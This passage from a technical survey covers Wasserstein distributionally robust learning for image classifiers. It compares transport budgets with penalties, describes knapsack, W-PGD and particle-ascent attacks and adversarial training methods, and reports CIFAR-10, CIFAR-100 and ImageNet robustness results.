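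The formula can fail at ρ = 0. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single input at 0, with a loss of 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The risk is 0 at ρ = 0 but 1 at any positive ρ, because moving the input any distance raises the loss to 1. This jump cannot happen if the ground cost is distance, the scores are continuous and ties count as errors, because every correctly classified input is then some positive distance from the nearest error.

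### Why no general formula converts ρ into λ

Under the classification error, the penalised attacker moves every correctly classified input that can reach an error for less than 1/λ. If no input is exactly at that limit, the attack costs

ρ = E[ c(X,A_Y) · 1{c(X,A_Y) < 1/λ} ],

where A_Y is again the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong for the true label. Converting ρ into λ therefore requires knowing how far the clean inputs are from the classifier's errors. A budget of 0.04 corresponds to λ ≈ 2 for the two normal distributions, but to λ = 5 for the four-point example, where the nearest input is 0.2 from the boundary. Retraining the classifier moves its boundary and changes λ again.

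García Trillos and colleagues use a formal argument to rewrite their penalised problem as a budget problem, but omit the details. They say the relation between the penalty and budget parameters "is not explicit", though a weaker attacker in one version should correspond to a weaker attacker in the other. One can find λ for a given budget by trial and error, because the transport cost of the best attack never rises as λ increases.

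For a smooth loss and a small budget, there is an approximate formula, although it also depends on the classifier and the data. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, limit W_p(μ,ν) to ε, with p greater than 1, and show that the highest risk exceeds the clean risk by about εG, where

G = ( E[‖∇ℓ‖^q] )^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, measured in the dual of the norm used for distance. For p = 2 and Euclidean distance, G is the root mean square length of the gradient. In that case ρ = ε², so λ, the slope of L, is about G/(2ε). The same budget therefore corresponds to different values of λ for classifiers with different values of G.

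### A budget too small to move one input

Suppose all the clean mass is on one input at distance d from the decision boundary, the ground cost is distance, and the budget ρ is less than d. The budgeted attacker moves a fraction ρ/d of the mass to the boundary. The transport cost is (ρ/d) × d = ρ, and the error rate is ρ/d. No plan within the budget gives a higher error rate, because misclassifying a unit of mass requires moving it at least d. With d = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, for example, the attacker moves 40% of the mass.

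No map can do this, because moving the whole input to an error costs at least d, which exceeds the budget.

By the threshold rule, a penalised attacker moves all of the mass if λ is below 1/d and none of it if λ is above 1/d. At λ = 1/d, moving any share gives a net gain of zero. This threshold is also the slope of L(ρ), which equals ρ/d until ρ reaches d. The budgeted attack is therefore one of the best penalised attacks at λ = 1/d, but it is no better than moving nothing.

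An attacker with only one input can split its mass by moving the input with probability ρ/d, where d is the transport cost of the move. The expected cost is then ρ. A transport budget of ρ therefore limits the average cost over many attempts, but not the cost of any one attempt.

Plots of error against a Wasserstein limit ε can also be misleading, because L is concave in ρ = ε^p but not necessarily in ε. For the single input with squared distance as the ground cost, the attacker can move a share (ε/d)² of the mass, so doubling a small ε quadruples the error.

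### The knapsack solution

With several inputs, the budgeted attacker has to decide which to move. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, solve this exactly for a finite data set. Let p_i be the mass of input i, d_i its transport cost to the nearest error, and v_i the mass that ends up misclassified. The attacker's problem is to

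maximise Σ v_i, subject to Σ d_i v_i ≤ ρ and 0 ≤ v_i ≤ p_i.

With a fixed budget, the attacker faces a fractional knapsack problem, which is the problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable mix of divisible goods. Every unit of misclassified mass adds the same amount of error, so the attacker starts with the mass that uses the least budget. Inputs that are already misclassified use none. The attacker then moves correctly classified inputs across the decision boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out, and may move only part of the last input's mass.

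Suppose five inputs, each with mass 0.2, are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 from the nearest error.

| Distance | Cost of moving the input | Total cost so far | Error rate so far | Slope of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1 |

With a budget of 0.1, the attacker uses 0.06 to move the two nearest inputs. The remaining 0.04 is enough to move half the probability mass of the input at distance 0.4, so the error rate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The corresponding penalty weight is λ = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

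The penalised problem at λ = 2.5 gives the same value. The inputs at 0.1 and 0.2 have net values of 0.75 and 0.5, and the others have 0, so the penalised risk is 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.25. The budgeted attack's error rate minus the penalty is also 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

No λ makes the penalised attacker spend exactly 0.1, though. Just above λ = 2.5 the attacker spends 0.06, and just below it 0.14. At 2.5 the attacker is indifferent to whether the input at 0.4 moves, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

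If the budgeted attacker had to use a map, the highest error rate would be 0.4, so splitting mass adds 0.1. This advantage shrinks as the data set grows. Gao and Kleywegt prove in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that if a worst-case distribution exists for N data points, there is one that splits the mass of at most one of them. With equal weights, splitting therefore adds less than 1/N to the error rate. For a test set of 10,000 images, that is less than 0.01 percentage points.

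The knapsack solution also shows how budgets and penalties can rank classifiers differently. If the budget is too small to move any whole input, Ho-Nguyen and Wright find that the worst-case error is

clean error + ρ/η,

where η is the distance from the closest correctly classified input to an error. For a small enough budget, the best classifier is therefore the one with the largest η among those with the fewest clean errors. A penalised attacker makes no such distinction once η exceeds 1/λ, because no input is then worth moving. Suppose that two classifiers get every clean input right, with η = 0.5 for one and η = 1 for the other. At λ = 3, both have a penalised risk of 0. With a small budget, the first has twice the worst-case error of the second.

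### An average budget and a per-input radius

A transport budget limits the average cost of moving the data, while a per-input radius limits how far each input moves. In terms of Wasserstein distances, the average budget is W_p(μ,ν) ≤ ε for a finite p, and the radius is W_∞(μ,ν) ≤ ε. An attack that moves no input further than ε also meets the average limit, so an attacker with the average budget does at least as well. Bai and colleagues explain that this attacker can gain an advantage by moving images near the decision boundary less and images further from it more. In the five-input example, a radius of 0.1 gives an error rate of 0.2, while an average budget of 0.1 gives 0.5.

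The worst-case error depends on different features of the classifier under the two limits. Under a radius ε, it is at most β if at most a share β of the inputs are within ε of an error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that under an average budget ρ, it depends on the conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average distance to an error among the closest share β of inputs. The worst-case error is at most β exactly when β times this average is at least ρ. In the example, the closest half of the inputs have an average distance of 0.2, so a budget of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 produces an error rate of 0.5.

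A budget may also have no equivalent penalty when it limits the longest move. Zhang and colleagues point out that the worst-case risk is then not necessarily concave, or even continuous, in the radius. In the five-input example, the error jumps by 0.2 each time the radius reaches another input. Suppose an attacker is penalized λ times the length of the longest move. A longest move of 0.4 then nets the attacker 0.6 − 0.4λ. This is at least as good as stopping at 0.2 only if λ is at most 1, and at least as good as going on to 0.5 only if λ is at least 2. No λ meets both conditions, so this penalty cannot reproduce a radius of 0.4. The fixed-radius ground cost avoids the problem because it builds the limit into the cost of each move.

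A per-input radius describes an attacker whose altered inputs must each pass inspection, such as someone submitting doctored photographs that a person might check. It doesn't account for total effort, because it lets the attacker alter a million photographs as freely as one. An average budget better describes an attacker with fixed resources to spread over many inputs, such as a spammer who has limited computing time and doesn't mind if a few messages look odd. If the spammer can rent more computing time at a constant price, a penalty is more natural.

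An average budget can allow conspicuous changes to some inputs. At most a share (ε/r)^p of the inputs can move a distance r or more, so for p = 2, one input in sixteen can move by 4ε. If ε is 8/255 per pixel value, those images can change by about an eighth of the full brightness range.

An attacker facing a penalty or a radius can decide about each input separately, but one with an average budget must know how the inputs compare to use it well. If inputs arrive one at a time, this attacker could estimate the threshold 1/λ from earlier ones and then move only inputs whose transport cost is below it.

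Bai and colleagues also use a budget when there is no attacker, to allow for ways a data set may fail to describe reality. For that purpose, it makes sense to let some inputs change much more than others.

### Gradient attacks with an average budget

Bai and colleagues write that even papers that motivated their training methods with distributional attackers had tested the resulting networks with per-input attacks. To fill this gap, they turned their first-order approximation into an attack called W-PGD. It moves each image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by a distance proportional to ‖∇ℓ‖^(q−1). For p = 2, an image whose gradient is twice as large moves twice as far. For p = ∞, all images move equally far, and the method reduces to projected gradient descent, a standard per-input attack. After each step, W-PGD pulls the images back so that the data set as a whole stays within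 the budget.

The choice of loss makes a large difference. Maximising cross-entropy or the difference of logits ratio (DLR) also moves images that are already misclassified, which wastes part of the fixed budget. DLR compares the true label's score with the highest other score and rescales the difference. Bai and colleagues changed it to be zero for every misclassified image, so these images have no gradient and do not move.

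They tested the attacks on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of per-input attacks, reduced average accuracy to 57.66% when no pixel value could change by more than ε = 8/255. With p = 2 and the same ε, W-PGD reduced accuracy to 61.32% using cross-entropy, 79.00% using DLR and 45.46% using the modified DLR. The average budget allows everything that AutoAttack did, so the two figures above 57.66% reflect weak attacks rather than robust networks. With Euclidean distance and a limit of 0.5, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 75.78% and W-PGD with the modified DLR reduced it to 61.69%.

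The same approximation gives a quick estimate of accuracy under attack. Bai and colleagues computed it for a batch of 100 images in about half a second on a small network, compared with 197 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimate is meant to be a lower bound, but it is reliable only for small budgets. At 8/255, it exceeded the measured accuracy of some networks. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) builds on this approach to train networks, also with p = 2.

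### The Wasserstein distributional attack

The knapsack solution requires the distance from each image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Le and colleagues estimate these distances in the first stage of their Wasserstein distributional attack and allocate the mass in the second.

For each correctly classified image, the search selects the few wrong labels with the highest scores. For each label, it takes up to 16 steps of length ε/4, each in the direction that most raises that label's score relative to the true label's. When a step produces an error, the search repeatedly halves the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one to find an error closer to the boundary. It keeps the nearest error found across these labels. Other attacks, including AutoAttack and W-PGD, can supply candidate points instead.

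The second stage chooses the mass w_ij that moves from image i to candidate j. Each image is also one of its own candidates, so its mass can stay put. With a loss of ℓ_ij at each candidate and a distance d_ij to it, the attack solves the linear programme

maximise Σ w_ij ℓ_ij, subject to Σ_j w_ij = p_i for every image i, and Σ w_ij d_ij^p ≤ ε^p,

where all w_ij are non-negative. With the classification error and one wrong candidate per image, this is the knapsack problem with estimated distances. The solution meets the budget, so its error rate is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

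Le and colleagues tested 18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images with 100 labels) and ImageNet (larger photographs with 1,000 labels). They measured distance as the largest change to any pixel value and set ε to 8/255 for the CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one ResNet-18 network for each collection. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

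| Limit | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 84.59 | 65.45 | 52.92 |
| average, p = 2 | W-PGD alone | 46.71 | 14.52 | 15.26 |
| average, p = 2 | AutoAttack candidates, optimised mass | 34.96 | 10.80 | 7.42 |
| average, p = 2 | W-PGD candidates, optimised mass | 31.42 | 8.14 | 8.29 |
| average, p = 2 | new search, optimised mass | 25.19 | 4.09 | 2.65 |
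| per-input radius | new search | 58.54 | 29.94 | 26.80 |
| per-input radius | AutoAttack | 55.54 | 27.68 | 25.26 |

At p = 2, the new search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks. Under this search, mean accuracy was 29.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.7% on ImageNet, compared with 45.6%, 23.2% and 35.1% under W-PGD alone. AutoAttack remained stronger under a per-input radius, the limit it was designed for, but took 5 to 25 times as long as the new search.

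The improvement over W-PGD comes from better candidates and from choosing which images to move. Splitting mass explains almost none of it, since the optimal allocation splits at most one image. When Le and colleagues optimised the mass for W-PGD's candidates, accuracy fell by 6 to 15 percentage points. The optimised version also had extra candidates, from a run with four times the budget and from the interval-halving step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the allocation. In a separate test of four existing attacks with p = 1 or 2, adding the interval-halving step lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding errors closer to the original images, which leaves more of the budget for other images.

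At p = 1, where the budget allows longer moves, the new search was not always best. It left accuracies of 2.03% and 1.30% on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in the table, while W-PGD's candidates reduced both to zero. One likely reason is that 16 steps of ε/4 can move an image at most 4ε, so the search misses more distant errors that are still within the budget.

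## Computing penalised attacks and training against them

Under a transport penalty, the attacker can search separately for the best destination for each clean input. For a smooth loss, this search is easy if the penalty weight λ is large, but a large λ also keeps the attacker close to the clean data. Training adds a difficulty because every change to the classifier changes the best attack. The main practical question is how to search for destinations when λ is too small for any guarantee.

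### Training with a large penalty

Sinha and colleagues train a classifier to have a low penalised risk on its training set. Let θ stand for the classifier's weights. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Draw a labelled input (x,y), start at x' = x, and use gradient ascent to move x' towards the destination with the highest net value.
2. Hold x' fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss there.

The second step holds x' fixed, even though the best destination depends on θ. This causes no error at an exact maximum, because the net value is flat there and a small shift in x' doesn't change it to first order. The slope of h(x,y) with respect to θ therefore equals the slope of the loss at x' with x' held fixed, a result known as Danskin's theorem.

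Now let the ground cost be squared Euclidean distance, and let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the input moves. In any direction, the second derivative of the loss is at most L and that of the penalty is exactly 2λ, so the second derivative of the net value is at most L − 2λ. If λ > L/2, this bound is negative and the net value is strongly concave. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches from any starting point. With λ = L and a step size of 1/(2λ + L), for example, each step cuts the squared distance to the peak by at least a third. The attacker can also check its progress from the length g of the net value's gradient at x', because the net value there is within g²/(2(2λ − L)) of the maximum.

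The guarantee for the weights is weaker: they approach a region where the penalised risk is nearly flat, which need not be near its minimum. After T training steps, the average squared length of the penalised risk's gradient is of order 1/√T, plus a constant multiple of the error left by the inner search. The 1/√T rate is the same as for training a neural network without an attacker.

The condition depends on the ground cost as well as on λ. Plain distance has no curvature along a straight line away from x, so increasing λ cannot make the net value strongly concave. Squaring the largest pixel change does not help either, because that cost has no curvature in some directions. The loss must also be smooth, which rules out the classification error and networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation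 for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units.

### A bound for every budget

If the inner search finds the true maximum, the average of h is known. Sinha and colleagues then use the upper bound λρ + E[h(X,Y)], from the comparison of penalties and budgets, to certify a classifier's loss for every transport budget ρ. The certificate holds for the inputs used to compute the average, and extending it to new inputs requires an extra statistical term.

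The bound is on the cross-entropy loss, but it also limits the error rate. A wrong or tied prediction has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or 0.693, so the worst-case error rate is at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. If λ = 0.4, the average of h is 0.05 and the budget is 0.1, then the worst-case cross-entropy is at most 0.09 and the worst-case error rate is at most 13%.

All this requires finding the true maximum. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed average is too small, and the supposed upper bound may be false.

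Sinha and colleagues tested their method on the MNIST handwritten digits, with λ at about 0.37. The net value was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. All the networks they compared had a clean accuracy of at least 99%. Their network resisted projected gradient attacks better than an ordinary network and networks trained on fixed-radius attacks of matched size. Training it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. When they halved λ, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods shrank. Against large perturbations, their method did worse than competing methods, especially when the attack limited the largest pixel change, and they describe it as one more heuristic in that range.

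### Why the condition makes the attacker weak

For the two normal distributions from earlier, with means at 1 and −1, suppose the classifier gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2kx)). A larger k makes the classifier more confident without changing any prediction. For label 1, the cross-entropy has a slope of −k at the boundary, where the slope changes fastest, at a rate of L = k². Strong concavity therefore requires λ > k²/2.

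The attacker moves an input at x to the boundary when the slope of the penalty there, 2λx, equals k. It can therefore flip only inputs within k/(2λ) of the boundary, which is less than 1/k if the condition holds. At a distance of 1/k, the classifier gives the true label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. Under the condition, the attacker therefore cannot flip a prediction made with more than 88% confidence, whatever the value of k. With k = 1, it can still flip up to 34% of the inputs. With k = 10, the condition requires λ to exceed 50, and the attacker can flip at most 2.5% of the inputs.

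Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that the condition can be met for realistic networks only by making the attacker useless. Computing even a network's maximum slope is NP-hard, and loose upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, are on the order of a million. The rate at which the slope changes is generally no easier to bound. If λ is large enough to guarantee the condition, the attack barely changes the images and the penalised risk approaches the clean risk.

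The upper bounds are loose, so the true L may not be very large, and the MNIST figure of 98% suggests that the curvature near the data can be much lower. But checking curvature at the training images does not rule out points further away with higher curvature, which a strong attacker would look for.

### Particle ascent

For smaller λ, the simplest option is to run the same gradient ascent anyway. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call this particle ascent. Each attacked input is a particle that starts at its clean position x and moves by

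x' ← x' + η[∇ℓ(x') − 2λ(x' − x)],

where η is the step size. The first term pushes the particle uphill on the loss, and the second pulls it back towards x like a spring.

In one dimension, particles with the same label never overtake each other if η is at most 1/(L + 2λ), so the resulting map is cyclically monotone. In the continuous version of the argument, if two particles met, the loss would push them equally and their springs would pull them apart in their original order. In two dimensions, particles can go round each other, which is how the two inputs in the earlier two-hill example ended up with a positive Monge gap.

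A more serious problem is that a particle stops at whichever local maximum it climbs to. For losses that are convex in θ, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that after H training steps, the penalised risk of the averaged weights exceeds the minimum by at most a term of order 1/√H plus the average shortfall of the attacks. Longer training shrinks only the first term.

They also construct a case in which training never changes the model. The model has a single weight θ between 0 and 1 and the loss θ(ℓ_0(x) − 313.7), where ℓ_0 is the surface with two hills. Training starts at θ = 1. Particle ascent moves the two inputs to points where ℓ_0 averages 313.7, so the slope in θ is zero and θ stays at 1. The best attack reaches an average of 476.5, which gives a slope of 162.8 and would push θ down. Training therefore remains at a penalised risk of 91.8, although the risk at θ = 0 is 0. They chose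 the constant 313.7 to make the slope zero, so the example shows that this failure is possible but gives no evidence that it is common.

### Sharing destinations across a batch

Multi-start particle ascent reuses destinations across a batch of B inputs. The clean inputs themselves are the first candidates. The algorithm then repeats two steps for R rounds:

1. Each input takes the candidate with the highest net value for that input.
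2. Each input's candidate moves K steps by particle ascent, with the spring still attached to that input's clean position.

After the last round, the algorithm repeats the first step and then updates the classifier's weights. Several inputs can take the same candidate, so reassignment can change the attacked distribution as well as the routes. In the two-hill example, the input at (−1,1) first jumps to (1,−1), the clean position of the other input, and both particles then climb the higher hill.

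After the final reassignment, no input would have a higher net value at another input's destination, so the map has no Monge gap on the batch, by the summing argument used earlier for the best attack. The algorithm also stops after finitely many rounds if each ascent runs to completion and the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Ascent can then end at only finitely many net values for each input. No round lowers any input's net value, and every round before the last raises at least one.

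If the clean inputs come from a density that is positive everywhere, the attack is close to the best one for any λ when the batch is large enough. A large batch probably contains a clean input within √(ε/(L + 2λ)) of any given input's best destination. Moving the given input there brings its net value within ε/2 of the maximum, and the first reassignment finds this move. A few inputs have best destinations too remote for this to work, but they add little to the average error.

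This argument hardly uses gradient ascent. It treats the batch as a grid to search by brute force, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that the required batch size grows at least as fast as ε^(−m/2) in m dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the batch would need about 10^1536 images. They used batches of 256 for CIFAR-10, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply there.

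With a small batch, reassigning first can make the attack worse, because an input may leave a point from which ascent would reach a high peak for a candidate that is better now but leads to a lower peak. Starting with ascent would avoid this, but the optimality theorem would no longer apply. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried both orders and found that reassigning first gave better attacks.

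### Maps from convex networks

Multi-start ascent finds destinations only for the current batch. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also train a second network to supply one map for all inputs. For squared distance, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the slope of a convex function. They therefore use an input-convex neural network ψ, whose output is a convex function of its input whatever its weights are, and define the attack as

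φ(x) = ∇ψ(x).

The architecture guarantees convexity because the weights between successive hidden layers are positive and the activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. For each batch, the attacker adjusts the weights of ψ by gradient ascent to raise the average net value, and the classifier then takes one step to lower its loss on the attacked images.

The last layer of ψ includes a quadratic term, which adds AᵀAx to the map for a matrix A with r rows. This term can move images in at most r directions. The rest of the network could add more directions, but in versions with r = 1 and r = 2 its contribution was only 7% and 9% as large as the quadratic term's.

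### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 network on clean images for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and then trained a copy of it against each attacker for another 50. The penalised attackers used λ = 30 and squared Euclidean distance as the ground cost. Standard adversarial training used projected gradient attacks with a fixed Euclidean radius of 0.5. They tested every network against a projected gradient attack and AutoAttack, both with a radius of 0.5.

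The table gives accuracy in per cent. It includes a map from an ordinary network with no convexity constraint, and two methods with an entropic penalty, which lets the attacker randomise.

| Training method | Clean | Projected gradient | AutoAttack | Estimated Monge gap | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-network map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 0.00047 | 3,612 |
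| Entropic penalty, particle flow | 91.03 | 53.28 | 50.37 | 0.00563 | 6,396 |
| Standard adversarial training | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 0.00081 | 659 |
| Entropic penalty, Sinkhorn | 90.00 | 53.12 | 49.61 | 0.00137 | 6,241 |
| Particle ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 0.00080 | 1,320 |
| Unconstrained network map | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 0.00325 | 11,051 |
| No attacker | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | – | – |

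Under AutoAttack, the convex-network map beat standard adversarial training by 7.45 percentage points, but training took about six times as long. In the figures Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report, standard adversarial training and both forms of particle ascent were faster than the convex-network map, although they write that only standard adversarial training was. They describe the run times as times per epoch in one place and as training times in another, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute values.

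Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.4 points lower than under the projected gradient attack for the convex-network method, and 3.6 points lower for particle ascent. A large gap can mean that a network's gradients have become uninformative, which defeats gradient attacks without making the network robust. AutoAttack is harder to defeat this way because it includes an attack that uses no gradients. Lowering λ in stages from 60 to 30 raised the AutoAttack accuracy further, to 58.92%. Keeping λ at 30 but taking 50 ascent steps per batch instead of 20 gave almost the same result, 58.81%.

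The learned map seems more useful for training than as an attack. In a separate experiment, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a map against one ResNet-18 and tested the altered images on other networks. Accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on the original network, but to 42–52% on four other ResNets and 49–57% on four vision transformers, a different type of image classifier.

On shifts with no attacker, training against a transport penalty lowered accuracy on new photographs but raised it on heavily corrupted images. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer sets of test images, the ordinary network, trained without an attacker, had accuracies of 87.12% and 83.14%, compared with 82.56% and 80.12% for the convex-network method. On images corrupted by noise, blur or simulated weather, multi-start ascent averaged 83.23%, the convex-network method 82.77%, and the ordinary network 81.92%. At the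 most severe level of corruption, the ordinary network dropped to 68.41%, while the other two stayed near 74%.

None of these networks is close to the best published results. In Bai and colleagues' tests, leading CIFAR-10 networks had an average accuracy of 75.78% under AutoAttack at the same radius, so the best of them was at least 18 points ahead of the convex-network method. Other published networks also have higher clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds robust networks at this radius with clean accuracy comparable to or better than that of the ordinary reference network. Larger networks and extra training data may account for much of the difference. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to set a record and left out the regularisation techniques that leading methods use. They expect their attackers to combine well with those techniques, but the experiment does not test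 this.

### How much the Monge gap explains

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that the two most robust networks also have the smallest Monge gaps, as they would expect from their bound on an attack's shortfall. The rest of the table does not fit this pattern. The particle-flow method has the largest gap but is the third most robust. Particle ascent has the third-smallest gap but ranks second from last in robustness among the methods that use an attacker.

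The gaps are also very small. For particle ascent, the guaranteed shortfall, λ times the gap, is only 30 × 0.0008 = 0.024 in cross-entropy, whereas any wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693.

Some of the true gaps may even be zero. If every image moves less than half the distance to the nearest other image, each is closer to its own destination than to any other image's, so reassigning destinations cannot lower the cost. Standard adversarial training moves images by at most 0.5, so a gap is possible only if two images are less than 1 apart. Such images would be near-duplicates, because a distance of 1 spread over 3,072 pixel values is a typical difference of under 2% of the brightness range. The positive gap reported for standard adversarial training therefore probably comes from the estimation method, which replaces the optimal transport cost with an entropic approximation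 and can only overstate the gap.

The same arithmetic applies to multi-start ascent. At λ = 30, taking a candidate at a distance of 1 adds a penalty of 30, so the true label's probability would have to fall by a factor of about e^30 to compensate. Images should therefore almost never exchange candidates, and without exchanges the method is just particle ascent run for longer. It took 30 ascent steps per batch at preset step sizes, while particle ascent took 20 steps with an adaptive step size. These settings, rather than reassignment, may explain much of its 5.6-point advantage. Running particle ascent with the same number of steps and the same step sizes would test this.

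Variations on the convex network provide the clearest evidence against the gap as an explanation. All of them have zero gap by construction, yet their accuracy under the projected gradient attack ranged from 43.4% to 58.5%. In one small architecture, raising r from 16 to 512 increased accuracy from 47.6% to 58.1%. With low values of r, the convex network did worse than particle ascent, which reached 52.4% despite its positive estimated gap. The range of directions available to the attacker evidently matters more than eliminating the gap.

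Two of the other experiments are consistent with this. In a regression problem with a single uncertain quantity, particle ascent is already cyclically monotone, but multi-start ascent still gave better results. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute this to multi-start ascent escaping poor local peaks. When they trained a linear classifier on features extracted from CIFAR-10 images, multi-start ascent had the second-smallest gap but was not the second-best method. But in a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the two best methods had the two smallest gaps.

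A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well: training against stronger attacks makes networks more robust, and waste is only one of the things that can weaken an attack. A direct test would compare the net values that different attackers reach against the same network.

### Entropic transport

An entropic penalty makes it costly to send all of an input's mass to one destination. It adds κ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the ground cost. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it compares the attacker's choice of destinations with a fixed reference distribution. From a clean input x, the best attack then picks a destination x' at random. Compared with the reference distribution, it multiplies the probability of x' by a factor proportional to

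exp( [ℓ(f(x'),y) − λc(x,x')] / (λκ) ).

The highest net value h(x,y) becomes a soft maximum,

λκ log E[ exp( [ℓ(f(X'),y) − λc(x,X')] / (λκ) ) ], with X' drawn from the reference distribution.

Suppose λκ = 0.1 and there are two destinations with equal reference probabilities and net values of 0.3 and 0.5. The attacker has to randomise, unlike one with a plain transport penalty, and chooses the better destination 88% of the time. The soft maximum is 0.443. As κ shrinks to 0, the probability of choosing the better destination approaches 1 and the soft maximum approaches 0.5.

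The advantage is computational, because one can estimate an average by sampling. But sampling is difficult in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. For the Sinkhorn method, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found the usual estimator too variable on these images and switched to a random walk that combines gradient steps with noise, using 8 particles per image. The 2025 particle-flow method moves 32 interacting particles per image. Under AutoAttack, both methods were within a percentage point of standard adversarial training, but each took more than nine times as long to run. On this evidence, entropic penalties make the mathematics smoother but do not produce more robust image classifiers.

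### Soft balls and moving penalty weights

Another way to change the penalty is to change the ground cost. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) do this in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* to cover training methods whose loss compares an attacked image with its original. TRADES, for example, adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to a multiple of the divergence between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. Such a loss cannot be computed from the transported distribution ν alone, because ν does not record which original each attacked image came from. Bui and colleagues therefore use distributions over triples of attacked image, original image and label, and assign infinite cost to changing the original or the label. With a fixed-radius cost on the attacked image, several standard training methods, including TRADES, become special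 cases.

The generalisation is to replace the hard limit at radius ε with a soft one, so that an attacked image can leave the ball at a finite cost. Bui and colleagues also let the penalty weight change during training. For a transport budget ρ, they minimise

λρ + E[h(X,Y)]

over λ and the classifier's weights together. The slope of this expression in λ is ρ minus the transport cost of the current attack. If the attack costs more than the budget, λ rises, and if it costs less, λ falls. This avoids having to convert ρ into λ in advance. Bui and colleagues report that the softened methods were more robust than the standard versions in various settings.

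### Transport combined with reweighting

Transport alone cannot make one kind of input more common unless it moves other inputs there. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, allow the attacker to change frequencies as well. Their penalty, from work first released in 2023, has two parts. The attacker first reweights the clean distribution μ to obtain an intermediate distribution η, and then transports η to ν:

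D_c(ν,μ) = inf { D(η,μ) + C(η,ν) } over all η.

Here D is a measure of reweighting, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of η from μ. With that choice and a penalty weight of λ, the penalised risk changes from E[h(X,Y)] to

λ log E[ exp( h(X,Y)/λ ) ],

and each clean input receives a weight proportional to exp(h(x,y)/λ).

In the four-point example at λ = 1, the highest net values are 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0. The inputs' weights change from 25% each to 38%, 28%, 17% and 17%, and the penalised risk rises from 0.325 to 0.384. Some other choices of D give the safest inputs zero weight, so training temporarily ignores them. This model suits an attacker who chooses which inputs to send as well as how to alter them, such as a spammer who sends more copies of the messages that get through.

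Reweighting adds very little computation, since the destinations are the same for a given λ and only one or two extra numbers need optimising. Birrell and Ebrahimi added it to existing methods, including TRADES and the soft-ball methods of Bui and colleagues, and report improvements of 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Reweighting helped in these tests even though AutoAttack only alters images and cannot change how often each one occurs.

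## Whether classifier and attacker can reach an equilibrium

Training a classifier against an attacker can converge only to an equilibrium, where the classifier and the attack are each the best response to the other. Pinot and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no equilibrium exists if the classifier is deterministic and the attacker is penalized. Later work shows that one exists if the classifier can assign a probability to each label.

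### The game

The defender chooses a classifier f, and the attacker chooses a map φ. The payoff is

J(f,φ) = R(f,φ#μ) − λΩ(φ),

where Ω is the norm penalty or the mass penalty. The attacker wants a high payoff and the defender wants a low one, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In Pinot and colleagues' version there are two labels, the classifier is the sign of a continuous score, and no input moves further than ε.

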